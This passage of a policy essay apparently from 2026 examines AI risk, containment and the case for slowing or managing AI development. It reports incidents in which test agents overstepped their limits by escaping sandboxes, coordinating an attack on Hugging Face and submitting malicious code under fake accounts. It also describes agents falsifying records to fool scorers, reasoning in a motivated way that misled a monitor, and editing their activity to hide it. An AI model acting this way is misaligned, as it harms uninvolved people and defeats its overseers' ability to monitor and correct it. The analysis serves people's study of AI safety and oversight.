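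Even models that lack good judgement could produce more work than people can review. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck. It cites Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If people still do a tenth of the work at the old speed, the whole process can go at most ten times faster, however fast the machines are. To go faster than that, a company has to automate some of the remaining tenth, which includes the checking. Anthropic already uses an automated reviewer, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that reading a model's written reasoning, the company's main method of monitoring, is becoming less dependable (*An Alien Mind*, 2026).

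A growing share of code and experiments that no person has examined would be one sign that it is becoming too late to stop. Companies can still reverse course while they control the computers. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Reversing course is harder when nobody notices a flaw. Anthropic worries that misalignment could compound as models build their successors. Developers could restart from an older model, but only if they knew that something was wrong and which model was the last sound one.

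### A system that can spread

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a different danger in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was responding to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including on the company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), similar agents could seize control of the whole internet through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

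Amodei's warning depends on AI continuing to improve at an accelerating rate, and on a swarm having greater abilities than OpenAI's and a similar level of misalignment. Pachocki gives some reason to doubt that misalignment will stay at a similar level, since he says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But he also says that progress on alignment may not keep pace with progress in intelligence.

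Amodei's forecast also depends on defenders not improving fast enough, but they have the same kind of tools as attackers. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Glasswing project, a model found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in important software. Anthropic reports that the bottleneck is now repairing weaknesses rather than finding them. The swarm's agents would also need to stay on powerful servers, whether stolen or rented, because an ordinary home computer cannot hold a frontier model. They would use the other machines to relay their commands.

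Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman and Musk publicly backed Amodei, but the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Palihapitiya may be right to suspect Amodei's motives, but they don't affect whether a swarm could do what Amodei described.

A clear warning sign would be copies of a model running on computers its developer does not control, and reappearing after people delete them. It might still be possible to stop them. Police and technology companies have broken up many ordinary botnets by seizing the servers that control them. But if each copy could plan and rebuild the network, there would be no central server to seize, and stopping them might mean shutting down whole data centres, along with the hospitals and banks that use them. It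 would be too late once nobody was able or willing to switch off enough machines quickly enough.

### Chips and methods everywhere

Supporters of a ban also face a deadline, because a ban will become harder to enforce. For now, inspectors could look for the thousands of specialised chips that a frontier training run needs. As the compute needed for a given level of ability falls and chips spread, more organisations could train a dangerous system, in smaller, less conspicuous buildings. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to bring advanced chips under supervision soon and to restrict research that makes training cheaper. Anthropic, which does not support a ban, agrees that detection is difficult, noting that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment.

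Governments could watch for this by estimating how many organisations can train a model at a given capability level, and how many of these are known to inspectors. The total will always be uncertain, because some organisations may hide their capability successfully.

The spread of chips could be reversed over several years, because chips wear out and a government that controlled the factories could let the stock shrink, but published methods can't be withdrawn. No particular number of chips makes enforcement impossible. A ban gets more expensive and intrusive as chips spread, so the limit depends on how much money and privacy people would give up for it. If the public became frightened, it might accept within a month measures it had refused for years.

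### Dependence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without a hostile AI system or any single breakthrough. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles one at a time, people lose the influence that came with being needed. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it, because an office that keeps slower human staff loses business and a ministry that ignores its AI adviser makes worse decisions. The losses also reinforce each other, because people with less economic power find it harder to win political protection.

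A small version of this dependence already exists. OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to AI agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on something else. OpenAI could quickly restart them, but a country that had spent twenty years closing such services and had stopped training people to run them would find it much harder.

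Governments could look for signs in the share of income and tax revenue that comes from human work, or test whether a hospital or tax office can operate for a week without AI. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention would take international coordination, regulation and efforts to strengthen human influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, notes that both assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. A financial crash, a war or a voters' revolt could interrupt it. Societies have reversed other trends that seemed permanent, though rarely ones they relied on for food and electricity.

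### Red lines

One answer to these problems is to agree on the thresholds beforehand, while nobody is under pressure to ignore them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross and effective ways to enforce them. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates.

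The call left the exact limits to governments, but its organisers suggested examples. Some concern how people use AI, such as giving it command of nuclear weapons. Others are close to the points above and would forbid systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, or that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them.

Such a rule is hard to write. At Anthropic, AI already writes most of the code that goes into its successors, and people authorise it. The company could keep approving this work while understanding less and less of it, and never break the rule. A limit on what a system is able to do avoids this loophole but relies on tests, which a capable system may recognise as tests. Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* said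 that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to slow the frontier deliberately.

### Whether anyone would recognise the moment

Critics doubt that points of no return can guide decisions, and a recent dispute supports them. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI research by AI is a plausible cause. This is about as precise as such definitions get. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company appeared to have crossed it already. If informed people disagree about whether one company has crossed a numerical threshold, they will probably disagree more about when public debate has become too damaged to recover.

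Some thresholds may be visible only in hindsight. Investigators might discover a theft of model weights a year after it happened. METR's measurements also lag behind the models, and its staff had to add longer tasks because the old ones had become too easy to measure what the best systems could do.

Other critics think there is no threshold to find. People's influence over AI may decline gradually, and historians could trace the decline to any number of causes. Kokotajlo accepts that control might fade over several years, and that this may have begun already. Delay is still harmful if the decline is gradual. If people lost a tenth of their remaining influence every year, they would have about 35% of it left after ten years, though no single year would account for most of the loss. The objection does defeat any plan to continue at full speed until there is a clear warning.

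Supporters of prohibition see this as a reason to stop well before the suspected threshold. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a threshold lies somewhere in the next ten years, and each year is equally likely. A run of safe years would then be a reason for more caution, because the chance of crossing the threshold in the following year rises from 10% at the start to 20% after five safe years and 100% after nine.

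This result assumes that the threshold falls within the next ten years. If there is a 90% chance that it doesn't, the risk is 1% in the first year and still only about 1.1% in the tenth. People who disagree about when to stop often disagree about this starting probability, which uncertainty about the date does not settle.

A rule of stopping whenever a threshold might be near would sacrifice large benefits if applied to everything. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for months because it feared misuse, then published it, and no disaster followed. Someone following the rule could have stopped there and given up every benefit of AI since. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He also thinks slowing down in 2023 would have gained little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them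 about the dangers of later ones.

Supporters can limit the rule to dangers that are permanent and have a plausible mechanism. That would spare most technologies and probably still cover superintelligence. But it may also become too late to build defences. Pachocki, who wants the industry to slow down, says there is now a "narrow window" in which to use the best available models to secure critical computer systems. He considers the need for such defences the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. If that window might also close without warning, uncertainty is a reason for haste as well as caution, and governments have to estimate whether moving too fast or too slowly would be the worse mistake.

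## How well has containment worked so far?

The incident behind Amodei's warning about botnets was one of several. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model tries to break into software or a practice network, and the testers switch off some of its usual safeguards to measure its full abilities. The models were therefore less restrained than the ones customers use, but the people in charge were specialists looking for dangerous abilities.

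### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running several models through a difficult set of hacking tasks. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it away from the internet and other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release was responsible for most of what followed.

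Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on those 198 began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another on an internal service their sandboxes shared, and used flaws in that service to reach the internet.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, mainly to find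 out how the automated scorer worked. The attack did not improve their scores, because most already had the answers they needed and the scorer did not make the extra check they were worried about.

Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong, and a few refused to take part. One hesitated because nobody had authorised it to attack a real company, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in.

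OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage did not know how significant this was. On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared service and it failed. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new message board by 8 July and had broken into Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. A security alert on OpenAI's network led to an investigation on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and nearly ten weeks after the first message. That same day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

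The damage was modest for such a deep intrusion. Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public data set. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. The company quarantined the research model's weights, isolated its sandboxes more tightly and paused some training. As of late August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

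The outside investigation had limits. OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance that it would not cover how effective the company's safeguards and planned repairs were. There were also too many records for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model misled them.

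### The test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. Agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network, and AISI left the internet open so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the limits of the test, across 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, went wrong.

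In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. It created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also posted public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

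The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. They found no resulting harm, and no agent had tried to break out of the sandbox into AISI's own systems. But the institute admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant, and that no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

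AISI now has to justify internet access each time it grants it, and is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It has also scanned about 40,000 transcripts from past tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the problem was mostly that the test was confusing. To find out whether it did, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident on a simulated internet, starting just before the attack. They edited the model's progress notes, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

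After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and break the limits of the test. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits in place. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The researchers also found that every clearly invalid argument they identified in the model's reasoning supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. For example, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers who use such assistants keep the same files. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. Much of their evidence is the model's own account of its thinking, which may not be accurate. Arghire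 (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic reached a similar view and judged the conduct severe.

The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions is the most troubling part for anyone who relies on testing. A developer could have asked the model whether it was wrong to attack a stranger's software, received the right answer, and learned very little about what it would do twenty hours into a difficult task.

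### Anthropic's own incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic described three cases of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Nobody had noticed them at the time, and the company found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of old tests. The office of US Representative Casar sent a letter asking whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no others. A fourth case, from January 2026, came to light in August while staff were collecting records for METR.

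The same outside partner had built all the tests involved. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. What happened next varied:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
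- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then realised that they were real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

These cases did more damage than the AISI test, and one of the reassuring details may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the research model's run, the model usually continued its attack. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it had relied too heavily on what a model said it believed, and that the models' reasoning looked biased towards whatever let the task continue.

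Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as serious. The company also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) added that the company had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, and that some were still awaiting review or better monitoring at the start of September.

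The tests before release had done little to prepare Anthropic for this. The company had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly equal to Opus 4.8's, slightly behind one other model and ahead of all earlier ones. The same assessment noted that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and seemed to know it was breaking the rules. Anthropic had therefore seen this type of failure but badly underestimated how serious it could become. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality.

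Failures also occurred outside these three organisations. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, though most were presumably less serious than a break-in.

### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. In each, an agent unable to solve its task could attack an uninvolved programmer's software instead. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code.

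| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | What complicates the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | It seldom suspected a test of its alignment (2% of runs) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | It stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | It often ran out of working memory, so the rate may be too low |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | It stated in 24% of runs that the results were fabricated |
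| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | It suspected a test more often than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | It suspected a test more often than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | It suspected a test more often than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | It was mostly practical obstacles that held it back |

The figure fell from 60% to 1% or less in the last three Claude models in the table, which are newer than Mythos 5. The researchers are unsure whether this shows rapid progress in alignment. The newer models were also much better at recognising alignment tests and generally behaved well when they did, which would produce the same drop even if their alignment had not improved.

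OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The increase may reflect greater capability rather than worse behavior. When GPT-5.5 held back, it was usually because it expected the attack to fail, and seldom because the attack would be wrong. A more capable model has fewer reasons to expect failure. Astra's figure is also hard to interpret because a model that thinks its surroundings aren't real may act differently when it knows they are, though its attacks were still outside its instructions.

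The size of any improvement depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's own replay of a broken hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. A 30% rate is a much stronger reason than a 0.3% rate not to trust Mythos 5.1 with an internet connection. Whenever Anthropic's newer models did harm, they had first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. But Mythos 5 had written the same thing on the real internet, where it was false.

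### How far monitoring has come

In both the OpenAI and AISI incidents, ordinary network security detected the problem. Neither organisation had a system monitoring the agents' actions in real time. OpenAI already used programs to check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble during much of its training and internal coding work, but it had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that its models were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it produced them.

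OpenAI has since made this monitoring mandatory for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they must pause the activity. The company eventually wants systems that shut down an agent without waiting for a person, which makes sense when hundreds of agents can join an attack within hours.

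Anthropic checked its newer defences against its three main incidents. The filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and those that check actions in its coding product would have blocked two. Its live monitors also caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A separate set of monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's persistent arguments that it was in a simulation.

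That failure complicates any plan in which one AI system supervises another. The monitor accepted a bad argument without conspiring with the model, and a model's self-justification can mislead its overseers even when the model doesn't intend to deceive them. Another difficulty is that many of OpenAI's agents aimed to falsify the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found deliberately false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small trials and easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but a technique that fools the scorer could still be useful against people.

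An alternative is to look inside the model instead of reading what it writes. Researchers in interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, have made some progress. Anthropic's staff found weak signs in Mythos 5's internal activity that it was less certain of being in a simulation than its writing suggested. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult to reach, so the team is turning to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on them, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

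Even good monitors can have gaps that nobody has measured. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, then clarified a few days later that its attempts to defeat the monitoring had covered one key component, not the whole system.

### Models kept from the public

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known model that a company has held back from general release. Anthropic instead offered it to selected partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, so they could fix their software before other developers' models could attack it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the journalist Casey Newton, who called the premise "deeply uncomfortable" because it means building dangerous models to protect people from dangerous models.

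Withholding a model from the public is still containment, because the weights exist and people are using them. The difference between withholding a model and not building it mattered in July. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that the public never had, and Mythos 5 was available by invitation only, so a ban on public release would not have prevented either incident. A ban on training these models would have prevented both, but Glasswing's partners would have lost the benefit of the project, which found thousands of weaknesses in important software.

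OpenAI restricted its Astra models differently, because they might have hacking abilities that it classes as critical. In August, before releasing the first of them, OpenAI decided to monitor the reasoning of every Astra-class model whenever the model could use tools. The summer's pause in reinforcement learning also applied to the newest models OpenAI intended to release. These measures delayed the work but didn't stop it, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

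Staged release lets people learn from a small number of users before there are millions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying more on staged release, live monitoring, and repeated decisions about whether a model may stay in use. It argues that tests before release cannot be the main safeguard, partly because in about 29% of transcripts Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. AISI ran into the same problem. It found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotaged safety research, but every model it examined could tell its tests from real use when asked.

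Companies now appear to be holding back more than one model each. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, others want training to stop, and staff are debating whether future frontier models should stay internal permanently. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

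Employees' fears are not measurements, and outsiders can check them only through the few evaluators the companies have let in. If the report is right, though, permanent internal use would be an odd outcome, because the company could use the model to help build the next one while the public would get neither the benefits nor a clear view of the risks.

### After an escape

Even when the agents in the 2026 incidents had broken into other people's systems, they still depended on computers that their operators controlled, so ending the runs stopped them. If a model copied its weights to machines elsewhere and kept running, nobody could stop it from one place.

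*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer for the research organisation RAND, considers three drastic responses that would remain if an AI system had already spread around the world. The first is to detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables the electronics the system runs on. The second is to shut down the global internet. The third is to send out specialised AI programs to hunt the system or take over the computers it needs.

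Vermeer found serious problems with all three and concluded that existing technical tools might not work. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to disable data centres would also damage power grids and hospitals, and some of the computers would probably survive. The internet has no single off switch, so shutting it down would require thousands of operators in rival countries to cooperate while losing their own means of communication. A program able to defeat a rogue AI might itself be hard to stop.

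These options are for the worst case, and simpler ones are available earlier. Hugging Face and OpenAI could close accounts, replace stolen passwords and rebuild servers because the agents had no independent base. Whether such measures are still available depends largely on how soon somebody notices the problem. AISI took three days to notice, OpenAI took eight days from the break-in, and Anthropic took about seven months in its slowest case. An agent could have used that time to try to establish itself elsewhere.

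### Two readings of the record

An optimist can make a good case from these events. The organisations found the problems and published them, and no disaster resulted. Many of the causes were mundane, such as a connection left open, a warning that did not reach the right people, or tasks with no solution. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Testers had also switched off protections that would have blocked much of the behaviour. All of these faults have known remedies, which the companies have started to apply.

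Isolation is not a complete safeguard, however. OpenAI had isolated its agents and tested the sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. The small scale of the damage is also weaker evidence for containment than it appears, because the agents could have done much more once inside Hugging Face. The harm was limited largely because they were only looking for clues about a scoring program. A more capable system with broader aims might use the same access to destroy data or entrench itself.

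The record also includes only the failures that people discovered. Anthropic's first search found three of four incidents and missed the fourth because staff had overlooked a set of files, not because a model had hidden anything. The much larger later search makes it unlikely that many similar cases remain undiscovered there. It offers less assurance about a system trying to stay hidden, because the reviewer was another copy of Claude and persuasive reasoning had already misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

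It is hard to draw conclusions about superintelligence from these cases, mainly because none of the agents seems to have been pursuing a long-term plan of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to escape oversight. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, but they mostly discussed their plans in reasoning that staff could read afterwards. A hostile superintelligence would presumably hide its plans better, so the rate at which people catch careless agents cannot be used to estimate how often they would catch a careful one.

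The failures are somewhat more informative than the successes. If developers had contained every one of these models perfectly, supporters of prevention could fairly have said that weak systems are easy to contain. Their opponents can't dismiss the failures in the same way, because there is no obvious reason to think that an organisation that cannot reliably contain today's models could contain much stronger ones. The opponents' best answer is that the organisation was not really trying, since its monitors were off and its internet connections were open. The main developers have been trying considerably harder since the summer, and their strongest internal models are already proving difficult to control, if Axios's sources are right.

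## What is the case for building AI and managing its risks?

Many people who accept that AI could become very dangerous still oppose a ban on building it. Some expect rivals to build it anyway. They also have four main arguments: a resilient society is safer than one that relies on keeping AI scarce; dangerous abilities cost less to develop over time, so people should use any head start to prepare; developers learn to make AI safe by building it; and delay leads to more deaths. The first three arguments depend on society being able to recover from any single failure. People who make the fourth accept that a failure could kill everyone, but think the gamble may still be worth taking.

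### Resilience instead of scarcity

The best-known case for resilience is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to resemble earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which factories took decades to use well. In their view, the harm a model does depends mostly on who uses it and how well people have protected the possible targets. A terrorist who gets instructions for making a pathogen from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each of these harder to get.

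Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" to mean any policy that limits how many organisations can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licences to build models and bans on open-weight models. They doubt that governments could enforce such limits for long, but their more distinctive objection is that the limits make society fragile. A country that has relied on keeping AI scarce has few other defences if someone steals the weights of a powerful model. Scarcity would also leave many services running on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which could spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. And if only a few companies may build advanced models, only their staff will have the access that safety research requires.

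Their recommendations instead include early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and help for defenders who want to use AI themselves. They think these measures make sense however AI develops. They are less sure about promoting competition and open-weight models, which would spread power more widely but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend promoting both cautiously, as long as governments stay ready to change course.

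That condition is hard to meet, since nobody can recall published weights. Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers should prefer measures that do no harm if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. By their own account, releasing open models could fail this test.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the risk because they consider catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research may be able to show it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further observations could settle the matter. Nuclear war is different, since no amount of study would remove most of the uncertainty about whether one will happen in the next ten years. They add that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of disputed beliefs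 that reasonable people can reject.

They also doubt that a badly misaligned system would get far. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. An AI system would have to do well at many small jobs before anyone trusted it with a large one.

The incidents of summer 2026 support part of this argument, since developers stopped the agents and changed how they run tests. But Anthropic had judged Claude Mythos 5 to be about as well behaved as its best earlier models, so its behavior on smaller jobs had not shown what it would do on a harder one. The asteroid comparison also has a weakness, because observing an asteroid doesn't bring it closer, whereas the surest way to learn whether a superintelligence would be misaligned is to build one.

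Kapoor and Narayanan defended their position again in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify unusual government powers. Their main counterexample is software that automatically searches for security flaws. These tools have been far better at this than unaided people for years, and anyone can download them, but they ended up mostly helping defenders, who had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was less secure, and for a time teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline.

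Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have done little to build resilience. It requires laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US federal government is not known for doing any of these well. Supporters of prevention can fairly object that society shouldn't rely on resilience alone if governments are too disorganised to protect hospitals from hackers. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If restrictions provide only those few months of delay, society will need the defences anyway.

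That answer works for cyberattacks and perhaps for pathogens, but it doesn't help against a system that could overpower people, because backups and vaccine stockpiles are useful only if people survive to use them.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved some way towards their critics' views. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, and described its outlook. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology and so will determine how fast society changes. They want resilience to become central and alignment to be one defence among several. They grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to protecting existing arrangements for their own sake.

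They also say they take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to measure progress towards it. Most tests use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between these tasks and open-ended research. In their first trial, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a similar gap. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. This was an early test based on a single human paper, so it is weak evidence about how long the gap will last.

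Narayanan made the larger concession in a September 2026 note on Anthropic's figures for automated research. He argued that even if AI does every task that people can specify, people will still be needed for the work between tasks, and that this bottleneck helps them stay in control. But he added that this control could break down under "full RSI", in which AI improves itself in a closed loop without people. He thinks this loop would be a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a developer uses or a definition of superintelligence.

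A rule against the closed loop would be prevention, because it would forbid a way of developing AI before anyone had been harmed. Narayanan and the supporters of a ban therefore now agree on at least one thing that developers perhaps should not be free to build. But he still disagrees with them more broadly. He doubts that recursive self-improvement would necessarily produce superintelligence, because he thinks the main obstacles lie outside the laboratory.

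### Preparing before a capability becomes cheap

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued that controlling which AI systems developers build gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They urged governments to also reduce the harm an AI capability causes once it has spread.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, treats this as a question of timing. She accepts that AI may soon help terrorists or criminals do enormous damage, but she thinks it would be a mistake to try to keep such abilities from them forever. The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly after someone first reaches it.

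Toner therefore distinguishes limits on the frontier from limits on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. A frontier limit applies to whoever has the most capable models at the time, and inspectors can look for enormous data centres. A limit on a fixed ability has to cover more people each year. She imagines a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

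Her alternative is to use what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a frontier model shows a dangerous ability and when almost anyone can have it. During that time, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies improve their security.

A recent estimate gives some idea of how long this period might be. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, the cheapest way to score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

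Suppose that a new frontier model can break into a typical water company's control systems, using $100,000 worth of computing each time, and that ordinary criminals will start doing this once the price falls to $1,000. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of *k* is

log *k* / log 13 years.

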